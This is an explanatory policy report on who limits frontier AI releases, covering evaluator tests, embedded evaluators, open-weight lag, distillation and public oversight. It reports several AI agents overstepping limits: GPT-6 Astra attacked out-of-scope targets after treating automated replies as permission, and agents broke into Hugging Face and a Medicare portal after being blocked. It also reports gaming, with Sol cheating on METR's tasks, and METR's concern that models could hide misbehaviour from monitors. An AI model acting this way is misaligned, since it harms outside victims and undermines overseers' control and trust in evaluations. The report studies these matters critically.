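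AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have detected the simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

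However, OpenAI had said at launch that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, the company's system raised 34 serious flags for Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol (about one in 740), according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Both results can be correct, because Astra may behave better than Sol on routine work and worse when it gets stuck on a hacking task. Which result should count for more in a release decision depends on how the company expects people to use the model and whether it cares more about typical or worst-case behaviour. Even at the reassuring rate, Astra would produce about 630 serious flags a day if customers gave it a million similar tasks.

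OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before AISI published. It kept on the classifiers that AISI agreed are designed to block this behaviour. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because that model did not stay within its authorisation reliably enough. Punto Informatico wrote that OpenAI suspended the launch for the reason AISI identified, but offered no evidence that AISI's test influenced the decision. The fault OpenAI cited is similar to the one AISI found, but AISI had tested a different model.

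AISI's next major result also came after the release. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats, including that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was actively defending the network, and that a configuration mistake made the task easier than intended. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations, which can improve their defences but can't restrict the model, to revisit their risk assessments.

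### METR's three answers about Sol

METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into trouble at an earlier stage, because the testers could not settle on a figure for the model's "50% time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

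Sol often cheated, for example by extracting a hidden answer instead of working it out. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
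| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

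METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the company's own evidence. AISI has had a similar problem, and reported in July finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

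METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was fairly easy to see, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that appeared to misbehave less, since that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

OpenAI started its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the date of METR's report, and released the model widely 13 days later. METR had given OpenAI no reason to stop, but it also could not say within a factor of 20 how long a task Sol could handle.

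METR disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR said this review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed the report's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

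Outside criticism can still change what a company claims. In May, METR published two versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report and explained how they differed. The second version took into account revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR argued that ordinary pre-release tests can't show whether a company is making its models behave better or only teaching them to evade monitors. To find out, an evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems. In September both leading companies promised something like this. Amodei said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised them "employee-like access".

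The companies then had to negotiate the terms. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

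Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

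OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that the organisations' projects are much narrower.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed, narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological part of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
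| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
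| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first project lasts six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may not withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

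In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher fired by OpenAI, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak has his own dispute with OpenAI, but he was also its technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

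The critics are right about the promise, because an employee at OpenAI doesn't need the company's permission to talk to each colleague. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what both chief executives described. It also covers whether the company follows its own safety rules, a question that thezvi found missing from all four OpenAI projects.

Even METR's position at Anthropic has limits. Anthropic compared the role of the six METR researchers to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR, which Anthropic chose, can only publish. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level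 access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

A small team with good access can still find a lot. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported that the pair found several new weaknesses.

### What the researchers want

Evaluators need access to models, and the companies they judge control that access. A group that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't get the next model. Some evaluators also sell services to AI companies or could be bought by one. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

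Other incentives push researchers towards alarm. Donors and journalists notice a frightening result more than a dull one, and the first team to report a flaw gets most of the credit, so researchers have a reason to publish before anyone has fixed it. Security firms that comment on AI risks may also sell protection against them. Readers can correct for some of this when researchers publish their conditions and uncertainties, as METR did with Sol.

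Researchers can also cause harm themselves. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. OpenAI described AISI tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol had live internet access and took two unauthorised actions. AISI had told it which networks it could attack, but not what it could do on the open internet.

RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent assessments, broad access to models and protection from retaliation. It also reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The outside researchers said the report kept their main conclusions.

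### Should the law protect uninvited testers?

An independent researcher who looks for jailbreaks has to ask a model for things its developer forbids. The developer can then close the researcher's account. It might also sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. It is unclear whether breaking a chatbot's terms of use counts as unauthorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers research into security flaws, so it may not protect someone who studies whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

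In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith research or suspend researchers' accounts for it. Companies have partly done this. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it permits good-faith testing through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic accepts reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne. But each company decides which research its programme covers.

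The best argument for legally protecting researchers who test models uninvited is that criminals test models anyway, so the threat of a lawsuit or a closed account mostly deters people who would have reported what they found. Uninvited researchers also have no contract that lets the company edit their work, and no invitation that the company could withdraw.

The main objection is that publishing a jailbreak gives it to attackers. Anthropic argues that responsible disclosure of ordinary software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and it wants its models to support that work. But it rates a public jailbreak as more serious than a secret one on its severity scale. Jailbreaks can also be harder to fix than software flaws, as Anthropic found when its fix for Amazon's technique flagged harmless requests more often.

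Software researchers report a flaw privately and set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish. The law could protect AI researchers who follow similar rules by testing only their own accounts, avoiding harm to anyone, telling the developer first, and leaving out instructions that an attacker could copy. The deadline matters because a company that can keep a report secret forever has much less reason to fix the problem. No repair will reach every copy of an open-weight model, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one might have to warn likely victims and never publish the technique.

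## How do attackers and rival developers change the limit?

Attackers and rival developers don't decide whether a company releases a model, but they largely determine the effects of that decision. Attackers use the model's abilities to cause harm and keep looking for ways around its safeguards. Rivals release models too, so a company that withholds a dangerous ability usually only delays its spread by some months.

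### What attackers have done with AI

According to Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. A person still directed much of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its model Claude to spy on government agencies and technology companies. Anthropic said AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work with very little human oversight. Outsiders can't check that percentage, because the evidence is in Anthropic's records.

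A year later, Google's analysts found a system that worked without a human. It studied security updates to popular web applications, worked out which flaw each update repaired, then wrote and launched an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The operator had connected it to several frontier models and to others running locally, so a refusal from one model might not have stopped it. In December, Microsoft linked an AI attack tool to a break-in at an internet provider. The attackers reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

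Such tools also increase the number of people who can attack. The FBI warned in November that a free tool called ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once (ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026)). But Google's analysts noted that attackers still mostly rely on stolen passwords and out-of-date software, and that the new tools leave traces that make them easier to catch. Many AI-written attacks don't work, but defenders still waste time checking them.

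*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI did some of the attacking itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 in 2025. The database counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from closer attention. It lists AI use as confirmed in about half of its 289 cases since 2023. In 170 of the 289, the reports don't name the model, so it is hard to know how many attacks a stricter limit on frontier models would have prevented.

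Attackers can also get around a limit on who may use a model by stealing a customer's account. Google's security firm Mandiant dealt with several such thefts in 2026, according to Help Net Security. In the worst cases, victims' accounts ran up $1 million in charges before anyone stopped the abuse, and thieves resold the access in underground shops.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards can wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. On its index, which combines the results of many tests, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5.

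The average is more reliable than any one comparison. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5, a much higher-scoring closed model that OpenAI released three days later. The index also measures general ability, and a model can be good at mathematics without being equally good at hacking.

AISI tested hacking ability directly and found in July that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks that each test a particular skill. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

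AISI acknowledged that it had few simulated networks and that none had anyone defending it. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap. It warned that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured.

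Other estimates for hacking are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of a 5.7-month lag, and Epoch put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). It is therefore too early to say that the gap is closing. All these figures could be too low, since *How far behind are open models* found that public tests underestimate the general gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four.

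### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals may catch up faster through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. Companies commonly distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to distill theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By October, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

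OpenAI has made a similar accusation. In September it described a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core group to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. No one has independently published the server logs or training data that could settle the matter, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse.

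Three US agencies supported the accusation in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government probably knows about it. But some of the details are doubtful. The agencies claim that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, though the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That is possible, but Fable 5's shutdown in June left Moonshot little time to collect the data before it released Kimi K3 in July.

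Large-scale copying probably happened, since two companies with separate records describe it and US agencies agree. How much the copying helped is much less clear, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from them.

Anthropic says Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the developer of GLM-5.3, tried to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities, found that the safeguards made the results worse, and switched to an older Claude and another company's model. US government testers later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass (CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*). If this account is right, Fable 5's safeguards worked, but limiting that one model did not stop Zhipu from getting much of what it wanted from other models.

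Anthropic says that new defences have cut copying on its platform by 90–99%. The Information's anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they considered less well protected. Nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic expects copiers to keep adapting and expects to keep responding indefinitely. It admits that it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defences.

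### What a few months are worth

AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relied on the same reasoning.

Suppose a restricted model reveals 1,000 critical flaws, and defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. After t months, they will have fixed a share of 1 − 0.85^t. If an equivalent open-weight model appears after 5 months, defenders will have fixed 56% of the flaws.

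| Lag before an open equivalent | Share fixed | Flaws left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 28% | 722 |
| 5 months | 56% | 444 |
| 10 months | 80% | 197 |

If defenders instead fixed 15% of the original 1,000 every month, the shares would be 30%, 75% and 100%. If they fixed 15% of the remainder each month, as first assumed, AISI's range of 4 to 7 months would give 48% to 68%. Doubling that rate to 30% would let them fix 83% in 5 months, slightly more than in 10 months at 15%.

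The share of flaws fixed overstates how secure an organisation is, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw to get in. If an organisation has ten of these flaws and each has the same independent chance of being fixed, the chance that all ten are fixed is 0.3% after 5 months and 11% after 10 months.

The calculation also treats a flaw as fixed once an update exists, but users still have to install it. Most attacks exploit known flaws that organisations haven't patched, and IT teams often have to test an update or shut a system down first, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Attackers can also use the update to find the flaw, so releasing a fix can temporarily increase the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox security fixes into working attacks. In October Epoch AI found that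 GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could do this with published fixes for roughly $1,000 each, before Firefox users had received the update.

New flaws also keep appearing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a jump in disclosed flaws after Claude Mythos. In the example, if researchers found 100 new critical flaws a month, about 815 would remain after 5 months instead of 444, and the backlog would never fall below about 667.

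Some of the omitted factors help defenders, who can repair the most dangerous flaws first. An open model may also match a closed one on tests before it is equally good at real attacks. Other omitted factors help attackers, who may steal access to the restricted model during the 5 months or find the same flaws without it.

### When every release adds little

A developer can use these lags to justify a release. If a free model already helps hackers, a similar closed model with monitoring adds little risk. It might even reduce total risk by attracting some attackers to a service where the developer can catch them.

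The argument is strongest when an equally capable open-weight model is already available, because nobody can withdraw it. It is weaker when a company only expects a rival to release one. Suppose two companies have the same dangerous model, and publishing it would cause 5 expected deaths a year. Once one company publishes, attackers have the model, so the second release adds no deaths. If each company expects the other to publish, each correctly calculates that its own release would add no deaths, and both publish. Together they cause 5 expected deaths a year that neither company's estimate includes.

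Small additions can build up as well. Suppose every company follows a rule that a release may raise the existing risk by no more than 10%. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level, and nobody has broken the rule. A limit on the total would eventually stop the releases, but somebody would have to add up the risk from competing companies.

At least one company's threshold shifts as public tools improve. Amazon's framework counts a hacking ability as critical if it gives material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", as Jackson and colleagues record. An ability that nothing public could match in February 2026 might no longer have met that description in June, when GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, even if Amazon had left its framework unchanged.

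The company with the strongest model can't honestly justify a release by saying that others already offer the same abilities. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so its existence didn't justify releasing one of those models without safeguards. But once the leader releases its model, companies with weaker models can use this argument, and they may also copy the leader's answers.

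### Does restraint only send users elsewhere?

The usual objection to a company acting alone is that its users will move to a less careful supplier, so nobody will be safer. Users do have alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. When a customer moves to an open model on its own computers, the original developer can no longer monitor the work or suspend the account.

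Defenders may adapt too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

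The reply is right about many honest users, who can do most of their work with a slightly weaker model. It is less convincing about the most dangerous attackers, because the extra ability matters more to them. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. An attacker limited to GLM-5.2 would have had a noticeably worse tool for at least some months.

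A lead also provides time to deal with abilities that nobody predicted. The AI blogger Zvi warned in December that some unexpected abilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. He was writing after the US government and several large technology companies had urged a rapid switch to new forms of encryption.

How much a company achieves by holding back therefore depends on how far ahead it is. The leader can delay a dangerous ability until somebody catches up, which may give defenders half a year. A company whose model is no better than a free one achieves very little. This gives some support to Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising that it would pause even without a significant lead.

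## What say do the public and other countries have?

The public has no direct say in whether a company releases a frontier model, and most foreign governments have little say. Both usually react after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a technology company and an Australian government agency during internal tests that neither organisation had agreed to take part in.

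### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the break-in had affected partner or customer data. It published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into such findings, because some data can leave even when a search of the logs finds no bulk copying.

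Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Hugging Face's users heard about the break-in within days and learned who was responsible five days later. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on other online services. It promised to notify the owners of those services but did not name the services publicly, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone else with an account there had to rely on the owners to pass on a warning.

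Users could do little. Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement, and OpenAI accepted Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for cybersecurity.

Other developers' deployment limits also affected Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because these contained real attack code. It then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, while Hugging Face had to work around safeguards designed to stop attackers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

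OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype, so a rule that gave outsiders a say only over releases would not have covered it.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the portal blocked its access to some information.

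Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had also read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or credentials, but Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the material the agent retrieved.

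The government released emails and text messages that show how slowly the news spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of these dates from those messages.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
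| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency by email, including about four weeks after its staff had recorded the breach (the total is 84 days if counted from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. On 16 September OpenAI published six other reports of misbehaving models without mentioning Medicare. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, OpenAI puts incidents affecting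 outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track."

In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he admitted that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without its email.

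The government also wanted some control over what the public heard. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement." The agency was still investigating, so it had some reason to want more time. But Australians learned of this message only because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the documents.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. HeadTopics says the agent did not break any current law. But ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and quotes Marles saying the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

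### How much risk would the public accept?

Surveys find strong public support for limits on AI. Four published in 2025 came from the Pew Research Center, the polling company Gallup with a technology policy group, Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute with the Alan Turing Institute, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI.

| Survey | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
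|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,410 US adults | Is the greater worry that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules |
| Ada Lovelace and Turing | 3,513 UK residents | How important is it that government or regulators can stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product? | 88% important |
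| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

These results are fairly good evidence that people don't want companies to decide alone. They are much weaker evidence of how much risk people would accept, because none of the questions gave a probability of disaster or described what people would lose if a company withheld a model. Someone who wants a regulator to be able to stop dangerous products may still disagree with that regulator about GPT-6 Astra. The surveys were also done before the incidents of 2026.

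People's answers about risk depend heavily on how the question is asked, so asking the public for a number does not settle how much risk is tolerable. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The first median is 750,000 times the second. The experiment measured what people expected, not what they would tolerate, but answers about tolerable risk would probably also depend on how the question is asked.

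The hypothetical model from the first section shows how a survey could influence the result without saying anything false. The model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.10% to 0.15%. A pollster could say that the model:

- makes the attack 50% more likely
- adds 1 chance in 2,000 of the attack each year
- adds about a 1% chance of at least one such attack over 20 years
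- raises an average person's yearly risk of death by 1.5 in 100 million

Many people might reject the model after reading the first description but accept it after reading the last. A good survey would show people several of these descriptions, along with the model's benefits, and check whether their answers changed.

People may also give steadier answers when they have time to learn about the subject and discuss it. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens over three weekends to make recommendations on AI policy in the EU. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Neither group had to decide what probability of catastrophe should stop a company from releasing a model.

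Who takes part can also change which risks count. The first draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, defined intolerable risks mainly by the dangerous abilities that people might misuse. After specialists from universities, companies, governments and civil society gave feedback in a workshop and in writing, the researchers added wider harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. A random sample of the public might have changed the list again.

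Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards include consultation alongside the main stages of managing a risk. AI companies' release procedures generally leave the public out.

### What other governments can do

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would define thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit's closing declaration, in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it.

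Allied governments had little influence and no vote when the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic needed the same licence to serve a British hospital as to serve a Chinese military laboratory. On its face, the order also covered staff at Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. When Commerce let some partners use Mythos again, it chose American companies and federal agencies. Foreign governments were already excluded from the early access programmes, and the order meant their citizens also lost access to a public product.

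A government has more influence when a company needs something from it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that changes to copyright law would encourage them to invest in data centres and train models locally. Australian security agencies also wanted local training, because it would give the government "access and influence" over leading systems. By November the government had refused the companies a copyright exemption and told them to negotiate licences with rights holders, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

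The other major governments have different advantages:

- The EU has a large market and the legal power to seek a model's restriction or recall.
- Britain has AISI, whose testing expertise companies value, but no law that lets AISI block a release.
- India has an enormous number of users. Altman said in 2025 that it was OpenAI's second-largest market. However, the government's AI guidelines of November 2025 relied mostly on existing laws, so it has no special power over frontier models.
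- China can't threaten to shut out OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither offers its models there. But it can influence whether Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which changes what any American limit achieves.

A country's threat to close its market works best against a product that people there use. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. It returned about four weeks later with age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. xAI restricted image editing within days.

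The same threat protects a country much less against an agent that a company runs on its own computers abroad. Even if Australia had banned every OpenAI product, the agent could still have reached the Medicare portal.

Australia is trying to deal with this kind of harm directly. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that can penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" crime, which would apply if a company's model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

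Albanese announced mandatory reporting, but the recommendation was only that the government "consider" it, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) shows. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not published the full review. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a reporting duty, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell victims. The duty would help people protect themselves sooner, but it would not give them a say in which risks a company takes.

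### Voting, hearings, consultations and courts

Elections give the public the broadest power, because a new government can change the law. But voters can't use an election to block a particular model they think is too dangerous, because they choose between parties on many issues at once and companies may release several models between elections.

Legislative hearings are better at getting information. In Australia, OpenAI admitted at a hearing that it had acted too slowly, and a senator's request revealed how officials had handled the breach. US lawmakers also questioned the Commerce Department about the Fable 5 order, but Commerce lifted the order after talks with Anthropic.

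Regulators hold consultations earlier, while rules can still change. The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice involved nearly 1,000 participants, which let outsiders influence the procedure that companies follow, although consultations tend to attract organisations with the staff and time to respond. The public had no such opportunity with the White House's testing framework, which remained unpublished.

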